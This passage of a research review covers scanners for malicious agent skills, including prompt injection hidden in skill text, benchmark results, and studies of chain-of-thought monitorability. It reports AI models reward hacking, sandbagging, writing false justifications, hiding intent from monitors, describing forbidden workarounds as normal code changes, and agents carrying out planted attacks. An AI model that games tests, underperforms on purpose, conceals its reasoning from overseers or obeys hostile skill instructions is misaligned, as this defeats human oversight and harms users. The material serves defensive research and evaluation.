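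The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that opening it takes at least a set amount of computation. Most cryptographers find it plausible that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. If they do, a harmful request can be hidden in an innocent-looking prompt so that some model can recover it, but no filter that runs significantly faster than that model can detect it.

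The consequence for error rates is severe. If $\varepsilon$ is a very small number, then for these disguised prompts

$$\left|\,\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

A filter that flagged 5% of innocent prompts would flag only about 5% of disguised harmful prompts. It could catch more of them only by flagging innocent prompts at almost the same rate.

But the theorem proves only that some model of this kind exists. An ordinary model that cannot recover the hidden request would not act on it. Ball and colleagues designed their model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. This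 precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't make the weakness likely in today's models.

A filter on the model's answers has more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that it can also fail, even when it has more computing power than the model. They construct both the model and the measure of harm so that an answer's harmfulness depends on something no efficient filter can extract. They agree that an answer filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The result is more relevant to answers with distant consequences, such as their example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients.

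Some researchers infer that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out. This appears to favour behavioural detection, but the harm may then be detected only after someone's data is lost. Running the action in a sandbox avoids the damage only if the sandbox reproduces the consequences that matter, and the consequences of a business plan may take years to appear.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model. Their proofs establish this as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but they don't show that a particular filter will perform badly on a particular model. The theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, which uses computation that Claude has already done.

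### Worst cases and error rates

An impossibility theorem and a measured error rate answer different questions. Rice's theorem and Cohen's argument have the form

$$\forall D\;\exists x:\; D(x) \text{ is wrong},$$

which means that every detector $D$ misjudges at least one program $x$. An error rate is instead a probability,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[D(x) \text{ is wrong}],$$

where $\mu$ describes how often each program turns up in practice. The first statement can be true while the second figure is close to zero. If a marketplace contains 1,000 skills and none of them resembles Cohen's contradictory program, his proof does not imply a single error among them.

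Attackers complicate this comparison because they choose $x$. Once they learn which cases a detector gets wrong, those cases may become common, and the old error rate no longer applies. Cohen recognised that every detection scheme can be evaded by some virus, even though any particular virus can be detected by some scheme. He suggested that defenders accept some false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

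A detector can also answer "uncertain". Cohen's contradiction requires an answer of "virus" or "not a virus" for every program, so a detector with this third option can use it for the contradictory program without being wrong. A marketplace can then refuse to list anything uncertain. SkillSentry's "unresolved" verdict could work this way. Some harmless skills will also be refused, and the theorems don't determine how many.

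A marketplace can reduce that number by restricting what skills may contain. Suppose it bans scripts and lets a backup skill use only a company tool with a fixed destination. It is then easy to determine where the files could go, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the skill can no longer contain an arbitrary program. Cohen similarly noted that no virus can infect a system that only displays files, but such a system is useless for developing software.

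### How far the results favour behaviour

When a harm is a definite event, such as sending a listed file to an unapproved address, a monitor has, in theory, an advantage over a scanner. The monitor only has to recognise the event, whereas the scanner has to predict it from the skill's contents. This advantage applies only when monitoring real work, because approving a skill after a sandbox run still means predicting later runs.

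The theory also allows a monitor to enforce explicit permissions. Schneider classes access control as a safety property because a forbidden run breaks the rule at the moment someone attempts an operation without the necessary right. A monitor can also enforce permissions that change during the work, such as a customer-service agent's power to issue refunds until its employer revokes it. But the monitor needs a record of the permission, and the theorem does not show how to work out what a user meant by "clean up my branches".

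Computing power cannot make up for a missing fact of this kind. If the honest and dishonest backup skills have identical files and leave identical logs, a detector that receives only those files and logs gets the same input for both and cannot tell them apart.

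## How well malicious instructions can be recognised

The thief's backup skill is a worst case, because nothing in its files distinguishes it from a legitimate one. Many malicious skills contain signs of their purpose, such as an instruction to hide an upload from the user. By late 2026, several research teams had measured how often scanners detect such signs. Their results vary widely, with one product's recall ranging from 2.5% to 98.6% depending on the test.

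### Harmful instructions among legitimate ones

Most defences against prompt injection look for commands in places that should contain only data. A skill consists of commands, so these defences cannot single out a harmful one. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* adds that the harmful command has the same authority as the legitimate ones around it.

A skill's instructions can carry as much authority as the user's own. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsMetric* that the software that loads skills typically passes their text to the model as if the user had written it, along with a reminder to follow it carefully. They regard this as a flaw that scanning cannot fix.

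Detectors that rely on the boundary between instructions and data do badly on skills, where almost every line contains new instructions. One such detector, Attention Tracker, uses a model's attention, the numerical weights that determine how much each part of a text influences what the model writes next. It looks for the shift in these weights that occurs when a new instruction appears in what should be plain data. In the attention study, it gave a malicious skill a higher score than a harmless one 56.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

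General prompt scanners also raise many false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the scanner LLM Guard on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. It flagged 44.6% of the malicious skills and 30.4% of the harmless ones, so an alarm is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. The harmless skills were the most downloaded in a large marketplace, so blocking them would affect the most people.

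Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools made for related problems, six of them defences against prompt injection and five scanners for ordinary software packages. Some had high recall, but only because they flagged so much. The worst flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

### What fixed rules catch

Chen and colleagues built a scanner, also called SkillsMetric, that doesn't use a language model. It runs five checks on a skill's text and scripts:

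- dangerous keywords and commands;
- statistical patterns typical of encoded or encrypted data;
- code that reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out;
- unusual combinations of software libraries;
- differences between what the skill claims to do and what its code can do.

The scanner adds the results into a score from 0 to 100,

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\hat{s}_i + \text{bonus},$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the result of check $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The bonus is 5 or 10 points when several independent checks raise concerns about the same skill. The check that follows secrets has the largest weight, 0.30, because complete chains from a secret to the network are rare in harmless code. A skill with a score of 25 or more counts as suspicious.

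Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones, most of which they made by inserting harmful material into real skills. They sorted the malicious skills into 16 types. The table combines four types that differ only in how they disguise code.

| Type of attack | Skills flagged |
|---|---|
| Sending out private data | 26 of 28 |
| Dangerous commands in plain view | 24 of 29 |
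| Disguised code (four types) | 77 of 104 |
| Running a ready-made program file | 8 of 19 |
| Fetching and running a remote script | 8 of 29 |
| Leaving a permanent way back into the computer | 7 of 11 |
| Misusing the computer's resources | 4 of 6 |
| Altering the computer's settings | 2 of 9 |
| Destroying files | 0 of 11 |
| Prompt injection in plain language | 5 of 12 |
| Social engineering | 2 of 3 |
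| Attack divided among several parts | 1 of 3 |
| Attack through the software supply chain | 2 of 2 |

The scanner flagged 166 of the 266 malicious skills (62%) and, judging from its reported precision, about 96 of the ordinary ones (5%). It did best on attacks that leave an unusual structure, such as a path from a password file to the network. It missed every skill that destroyed files, because these used the same standard commands as a legitimate clean-up script.

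The five prompt injections the scanner caught happened to contain blocks of code. Its rules could not match the plain-language instructions themselves, so it offers almost no protection against semantic malware. Some of the other figures come from samples too small to rely on. For example, the scanner caught none of the 11 cases of destroying files, which is still consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 28%.

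Speed is the main advantage of fixed rules. The scanner processed 142 skills a second, so it could check the instruction files of a marketplace with 138,000 skills in about 16 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also ran 150 of the skills containing harmful code with Claude Opus 4.6, in a sandbox with fake credentials. Claude's responses showed some awareness of the danger in 69.3% of cases, about the same as the scanner's 67.5% for comparable attacks. But the two methods did well on different attacks. Claude recognised 84% of the skills that ran a ready-made program file, compared with the scanner's 42%, while the scanner was far better at detecting one kind of concealed code. This is a reason to combine the two methods, although the measure of awareness is crude. A response counted if it contained a word such as "malicious" or "credential", and a model can mention a credential without recognising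 any danger.

### Language models as readers

A scanner that reads for meaning should do better on plain-language attacks, and several tests support this. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each task, an agent receives an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and a skill to help with it. Ten of the malicious skills came from a real marketplace. The researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills.

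Existing scanners checked the skill packages before any agent ran. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91 malicious packages. Cisco's scanner, using fixed rules, flagged 26 of them and 5 of the 50 harmless ones. The best outside scanner, which uses a language model, flagged 50 malicious and 4 harmless packages.

VirusTotal's failure to detect any of the attacks is less surprising given that antivirus engines mainly recognise known files, addresses and code patterns. Zhuang and colleagues had directed the attacks to inert addresses for safety, which left the engines little to recognise.

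The researchers' own judge did much better, flagging 80 malicious packages and only 2 harmless ones. It was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, instructed to consider whether a skill would lead to unsafe behaviour during an ordinary task. This result is good evidence that the text of these skills revealed the danger to a reader looking for it. But the researchers used expert analysis to choose the attacks, and they based the judge's instructions partly on expert analysis of plausible attacks, so another team's attacks might be harder for the judge to recognise.

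GPT-5.4-mini recognised most of the attacks as an inspector, but when it took part in the experiment as an agent, it rarely blocked them and often carried them out as part of its task. Working on the 91 malicious tasks with a simple set of tools, it never explicitly blocked an attack, and 43 attacks succeeded. In OpenAI's Codex, it blocked 2 and carried out 64. In many of the other runs, it never reached the harmful step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked many more attacks, 56 in Claude Code, but 33 still succeeded.

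Language models also did better in Guo and colleagues' larger test, though false alarms increased too. The table gives 7 of the 12 configurations tested.

| Detector | Uses a language model to read the skill | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | no | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Sentry, rules only | no | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Cisco, rules only | no | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| SkillScan-Security | no | 84.0% | 63.6% |
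| AI-Infra-Guard | yes | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with model | yes | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, with model | yes | 98.4% | 23.4% |

Adding a model to Sentry's scanner raised its recall by about 70 percentage points and its false positive rate by about 10. That is a large improvement, but a marketplace using the combined scanner would still have to review or reject nearly a quarter of its most popular harmless skills.

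Guo and colleagues' totals are hard to reconcile with their summary, which says that the strongest detector collapses on prompt injection. Sentry's full scanner missed only 64 of the 3,944 malicious skills. Even if all 64 had been among the roughly 1,300 that used prompt injection, it would have caught about 95% of that group. The weaker scanners missed far more skills, so their detection could have collapsed on prompt injection.

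### Reading only the suspicious passages

Having a capable model read every skill in full costs money, and a long skill can bury one harmful line in pages of ordinary documentation. The attention study proposes a cheaper system, Locate-and-Judge, which works in four steps:

1. A parser splits the skill into passages, following its headings, paragraphs, lists and blocks of code.
2. A very small language model reads the skill, and the system measures how much attention it gives each passage.
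3. The five passages with the highest scores go to a larger model, the judge, with a little of the surrounding text.
4. The judge estimates how likely each passage is to contain a malicious instruction. The system flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

The second step relies on the idea that a malicious instruction can only work if the agent's model pays attention to it. A model computes attention many times in parallel, so the system averages the results. For a token $i$ in the skill,

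$$A_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h}\sum_{q} \alpha_h(q, i),$$

where $\alpha_h(q, i)$ is the attention that token $q$ gives to token $i$ in parallel computation $h$, and $N$ is the number of values in the sum. The tokens $q$ are ones that follow the skill in the prompt. A passage's score is the sum of $A_i$ over its tokens. Attention Tracker looks for a shift that skills obscure, but this method only needs the harmful passage to rank among the most influential ones.

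In a laboratory test with 21 malicious and 120 harmless skills, the harmful passage was among the top five passages for 18 of the malicious skills, but the judge flagged only 11 (52% recall), with no false alarms. In most of the misses, the judge read the harmful instruction and classified it as acceptable. This is partly because the researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They also created the attacks with Schmotz and colleagues' method, and many of that team's instructions are harmful only under certain company policies. A judge that sees a passage without the policy may have no good reason to flag it.

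The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. The judge's reading cost about $34, compared with about $76 for reading every skill in full. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills, including some that only the full reading had flagged. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use security tools, and 27 as false alarms. The other 121 remained in dispute.

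The reported precision of 83% is 131 divided by the 158 skills classed as either malicious or false alarms. It depends heavily on leaving out the 121 disputed skills. Precision would be 47% if all of these were harmless and 90% if all were malicious. Counting the dual-use tools as false alarms would lower either figure.

Of the 131 malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge found 109, while the same judge reading the full text found 81. The gap was wider among the 82 skills that posed as something useful, where Locate-and-Judge found 68 and the full reading found 37. The researchers think that long, harmless documentation weakened the warning signs for the judge. However, the full reading also caught 22 skills that Locate-and-Judge missed, mostly because the parser had not isolated the harmful line. Nobody knows how many malicious skills both methods missed, so these figures don't establish the system's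 recall across the marketplaces. The laboratory result suggests that recall could be much lower than 109 out of 131.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

A detector may also learn the habits of whoever assembled its training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MaliciousSkillBench* by combining 13 public collections of skills. After removing duplicates and skills with contradictory labels, they had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless ones.

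Their strongest classifier was a simple one that learns which words are typical of malicious skills. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of its F1 for malicious skills and its F1 for harmless ones. It scored 0.932 when they divided the skills at random into training and test sets, and still scored 0.916 when they kept groups of similar malicious skills together so that variants of one attack could not appear in both sets. The score fell to 0.665 when they held back three entire collections for the test.

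The classifier still caught 802 of 839 malicious skills from the unfamiliar collections, a recall of 95.6%. But it also flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones, or 62.4%, compared with about 9% in the random test. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar writing style as a sign of danger. In a marketplace where 2% of skills are malicious, about 97 of every 100 alarms would be false at these rates.

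One collection supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills in this test and 293 of the 340 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate might have been very different with another collection. The result is still worrying, because a scanner in use constantly has to check skills by new authors.

Commercial and open-source scanners didn't reliably distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. On the same unfamiliar skills, Cisco's scanner flagged 2.5% of the malicious ones and 1.1% of the harmless ones. SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, flagged no malicious skills and three harmless ones. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones (49.9% against 25.3%). Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file, so the scanners couldn't detect attacks in accompanying scripts.

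Enough studies have tested Cisco's scanner to show how much a result depends on the test. These figures are all for versions of the scanner that don't use a language model.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, real skills in original form | 98.6% | not measured |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 29% | 10% |
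| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers used the scanner. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised any alert, while Wang and colleagues required an alert of high or critical severity. The rest probably comes from differences in the skills they tested. A buyer who saw only one of these rows could reasonably conclude that the scanner was excellent, mediocre or useless, depending on the row.

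### What real malicious skills look like

The best test set would resemble the attacks that people encounter, but these come from a few sources. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from a public marketplace and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. Of the 703 skills, 607 instructed the user or agent to install a fake program that was described as necessary. VirusTotal did well on such skills and ranked first among the detectors, but its recall differed by 66 percentage points between the real skills and other parts of the collection.

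For this reason, they generated another 3,214 malicious skills covering a wider range of attacks, and kept only those that worked in a sandbox. These skills test a detector more broadly but don't show how common each attack is.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, which sells software-security products, analysed 542,207 software components of several kinds between July and October 2026. Among the agent skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means putting hostile instructions in a tool's description. None ran code when installed. 44% contained instructions telling the agent to send data out.

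These figures come from a vendor and describe the skills that its own analysis flagged. An instruction to send data out may also be legitimate, as in a real backup skill. The zero is especially easy to misread because a skill can contain malicious code and still run nothing at installation. Guo and colleagues explain that malicious software packages usually run when someone installs them, whereas a malicious skill runs later, while the agent is working on a task.

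The fake programs in Guo and colleagues' collection make any count of semantic malware uncertain. A skill that tells an agent to install malware does its damage with malicious code, so it isn't semantic malware. But the attack begins with a written instruction that a scanner could recognise. Ox's figures support the claim that written instructions are an important route for attacks, but they don't show how many attacks use no malicious code.

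### One judge with different evidence

Most of these comparisons change the scanner, the model and the evidence at once. Truong-Le and colleagues kept the judge and the skills the same and varied only the evidence. They assembled 700 skills, used 560 for development, and kept 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones for the final test.

They first tried existing scanners on these 140 skills. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model, Qwen3-8B, increased both kinds of error: the scanner then caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. A set of general malware rules caught 73 malicious skills and flagged 49 harmless ones. These rules raised an average of 106 alerts on each harmless skill and 60 on each malicious one, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to danger.

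Truong-Le and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found that adding a language model raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 35.6% to 92.7%. But Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, which is probably a more capable model. Truong-Le and colleagues also flagged a skill on any alert when they ran the scanner without the model, but used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe when they ran it with the model. Their result is a reason to be wary of that configuration, but not good evidence against language models in general.

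The judge in the main comparison was a group of language models that investigated each skill and reached a joint verdict. It always received the skill's text, and in some conditions it also received findings from a static scan, a record from a sandbox run, or both.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
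| Text and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

F1, the score that combines precision and recall, can also be written in terms of these counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{missed}}.$$

Given only text, the judge caught 54 skills, missed 26 and raised 21 false alarms. Its F1 score, which is high only when both kinds of error are low, is therefore 108 divided by 155, or 0.70.

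Adding static findings led the judge to raise 18 fewer false alarms but miss 26 more malicious skills, perhaps because it treated a lack of rule matches as a sign that a skill was safe. Runtime evidence reduced both kinds of error. With static findings and runtime evidence together, the judge caught five more malicious skills than with runtime evidence alone, without raising any new false alarms. These results are the most direct support so far for giving a judge a record of behaviour as well as the text.

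However, the "runtime evidence" came partly from judging what the instructions meant. Claude Opus 4.8 ran each skill in the sandbox and was told to try only the safe steps. If it found an instruction to steal credentials, for example, it was to skip that step and record the instruction and its reason for refusing. The system treated a clearly dangerous instruction in the skill's files as strong evidence even if Claude had not carried it out. It gave such an instruction at least 85 points out of 100, and 35 was enough to count as malicious.

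The improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 therefore reflects both what the programs did in the sandbox and a second opinion from Claude about what the skill's instructions meant. None of the four conditions gave the judge Claude's opinion without a sandbox run, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Runtime Skill Audit also mixed text with behaviour, since its judge could use the contents of files that the agent had read.

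The test was also small. Five false alarms among 60 harmless skills are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 18%, and each skill was run in the sandbox only once. Two-thirds of the harmless skills in the full collection came from a curated public list, and Truong-Le and colleagues had not independently checked them for security problems. If some were malicious, a few of the false alarms could have been correct detections. A few wrong labels would probably not reverse the system's large advantage over text alone, but they make the exact scores uncertain, as does the small sample.

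### Where the errors come from

Some errors occur because the same instructions can be read as innocent or malicious. One false alarm in Truong-Le and colleagues' study involved a research skill whose installation instructions download and run a script from a software company. The skill also sends an access key to an online service, which the service requires. The judge's report described the installation command as a harmless setup step in one place and as a way of running remote code in another. It ended with a score of 92 out of 100 and a verdict of malware, although the runtime evidence alone had scored below the threshold.

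Sometimes the text of an instruction doesn't contain enough information to tell whether it is malicious. For example, deleting a project folder is routine if the folder holds temporary files but destructive if it holds someone's only copy of their work. Chen and colleagues conclude that a scanner would need information about what the command deletes and why.

Security tools cause a different problem, because they have to contain dangerous material to be useful, and a detector can recognise the subject correctly but misjudge the purpose. When Chen and colleagues applied their scanner to 138,133 real skills, the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate tools, such as antivirus scanners and programs for testing a company's defences. Many of the false alarms in the attention study had a similar cause. Some flagged skills warned users about malware, and others contained fake passwords for testing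 software that searches for leaked passwords.

Unfamiliar wording can make an honest author's skill look suspicious, as it apparently did to Wang and colleagues' classifier. It can also hide a malicious instruction from a keyword list. In the attention study's laboratory test, a method that chose passages by keyword found the harmful one in 18 of 21 skills. Keeping ten passages instead of five didn't help, because the method never considered passages without a listed word. The attention-based method found the harmful passage in 20 of 21 skills when it kept ten passages.

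Finally, some of the errors may be in the labels used for scoring. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that one public collection listed as malicious and another as harmless. Guo and colleagues could confirm attacks through code by recording what the programs did, but prompt injections often left no such record, so another language model had to decide whether they had worked. Two human reviewers agreed with all 300 labels they checked, which is reassuring, but they were reviewing existing labels rather than assigning their own.

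Wang and colleagues excluded their 34 contradictory skills from the scores, and the attention study excluded its 121 disputed ones. This is reasonable when nobody knows the right answer. But the excluded skills are probably among the hardest to judge, and a scanner in a real marketplace has to classify them too.

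## Whether an agent's own reasoning is reliable evidence

Some of these disputed cases would be easier to judge if the detector could also read the agent's reasoning, which might explain, for example, why the agent deleted a project folder. But the agent under suspicion writes that reasoning, and may leave out the real cause of an action or give a false one that misleads the detector.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI systems which "think" in human language give people an unusual chance to monitor their reasoning for the intent to misbehave. They recommend combining this monitoring with other methods because it misses some misbehaviour, and they warn that developers' design decisions could remove the chance to do it.

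Investigators have already relied on agents' reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), he wrote that the work would have been much harder without the agents' reasoning. That is evidence that such reasoning helps explain a known incident, which is easier than detecting an unknown one.

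### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the tests pass without solving the task, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught about 60% of the cases when it saw only the actions and about 95% when it also saw the reasoning, in which the trained model often stated its plan. Training had not yet penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, so it had no incentive to hide the plan there.

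Researchers call the underlying property monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, uses the same tests and describes three kinds:

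- The researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The model produces something with a property that the researchers can check, such as code that cheats, and the monitor has to predict whether the property is present.

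The score multiplies the monitor's success on positive cases by its success on negative ones:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything or if it flags nothing. The imaginary marketplace detector described earlier, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would score 0.855.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better when they could read the agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning generally helped. OpenAI saw the same pattern in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average benefit is probably an overestimate for detecting an act such as stealing a file, because it includes tests about hints and solution steps. Those tests concern how a model reached its answer, which the answer often doesn't reveal, whereas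 a theft leaves a record.

OpenAI accepts that for many severe harms, an agent's actions are enough to incriminate it. It values reasoning most for detecting subtle misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake. Its main example is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or chose not to give it.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a simpler measure. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same output (coverage). Several leading models scored highly. The method is convenient because nobody has to stage any misbehaviour, but for the same reason a high score doesn't show that a monitor would catch a model trying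 to deceive it. Emmons and colleagues present the method as a complement to tests in which a model tries to deceive a monitor.

### Causes that the reasoning omits

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

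Zaman and Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed by other measures. This is a fair correction to the claim that the reasoning was fake, but it is less help to a monitor looking for a hostile instruction. The monitor has to detect the instruction's influence, and a passing effect on the steps is easy to miss.

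*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. An acknowledgement of the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A reader would therefore have found an acknowledgement in about a third of the answers, compared with about 88% of the reasoning. Acknowledgements were far more common than in the models Anthropic tested, but because the models were different, the results don't show a trend.

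A hint is like a prompt injection in that both are text that changes what a model does. But a model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question with little reasoning. Planning a theft with many steps takes more reasoning, and the model may have to write more of it down.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Baker and colleagues also penalised their model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention to do so, and the monitor became much less useful.

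Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced an extreme version of this in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then tried to repair it. Their repair rewards reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. The quantity they increase is

$$I(O;Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z),$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $H$ a measure of uncertainty. It is large when someone who has read the prompt learns a lot more about the output by reading the reasoning too. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model gets no lesson in what a particular monitor looks for. A further constraint limits how far the output that follows a given piece of reasoning may change, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

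| Version of the model | Solutions that cheated | Cheating caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired, without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with the constraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor in this test saw only the reasoning. Before the repair, it was less likely to flag a cheating solution than an honest one. After the full repair, an alarm was again evidence of cheating, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

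Developers can also lose evidence when they shorten a model's reasoning to cut costs. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. They scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined, and the average on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Their fix recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. The loss was modest, and the questions did not involve harmful actions.

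### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The evidence was more reassuring in early 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, introduced a measure called controllability, which is how often a model obeys instructions about its own reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning from a monitor either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in long passages and most of the models tested stayed below 10%.

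Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that monitorability had fallen. Astra had more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens, OpenAI measured controllability at 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test and got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

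Astra also needs less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that saw only an agent's reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter, sometimes empty reasoning. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but remained in two test settings. The researchers had changed something there that shifted Astra's answers, yet Astra's reasoning contained a plausible rationale that didn't mention the change. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal restructuring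 of the code, while Sol more often said it was bypassing the restriction.

Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored higher only because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything still did worse on Astra overall, so the gain from actions didn't make up for the loss from reasoning.

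OpenAI then gave the models harmful assignments and, in some tests, told them to avoid detection. The results differed by type of harm:

- **Attacking a planted target.** A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra had not been told about monitoring, and substantially fewer when it had. A monitor that saw the whole trajectory caught them all.
- **Sabotaging OpenAI's own systems, in a reconstruction.** Monitors with access to actions did much better than one limited to reasoning. Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor that saw everything, but OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.
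- **Sandbagging on a test of dangerous knowledge.** When told to avoid detection, Astra was caught less than 11% of the time by a monitor reading its reasoning, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The production monitor saw the full trajectory and caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model.

The agents' actions exposed the attacks and the sabotage even when their reasoning was uninformative, because both left a conspicuous record. The decline in monitorability matters most for sandbagging, which leaves no such record.

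Astra still cannot conceal everything. OpenAI asked it to solve long maths problems secretly while doing programming work, choosing problems that it can solve only by reasoning in text. A monitor looking for unrelated maths detected the hidden work every time. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that requires little reasoning, though the range of such misbehaviour grows as models become able to do more without reasoning.

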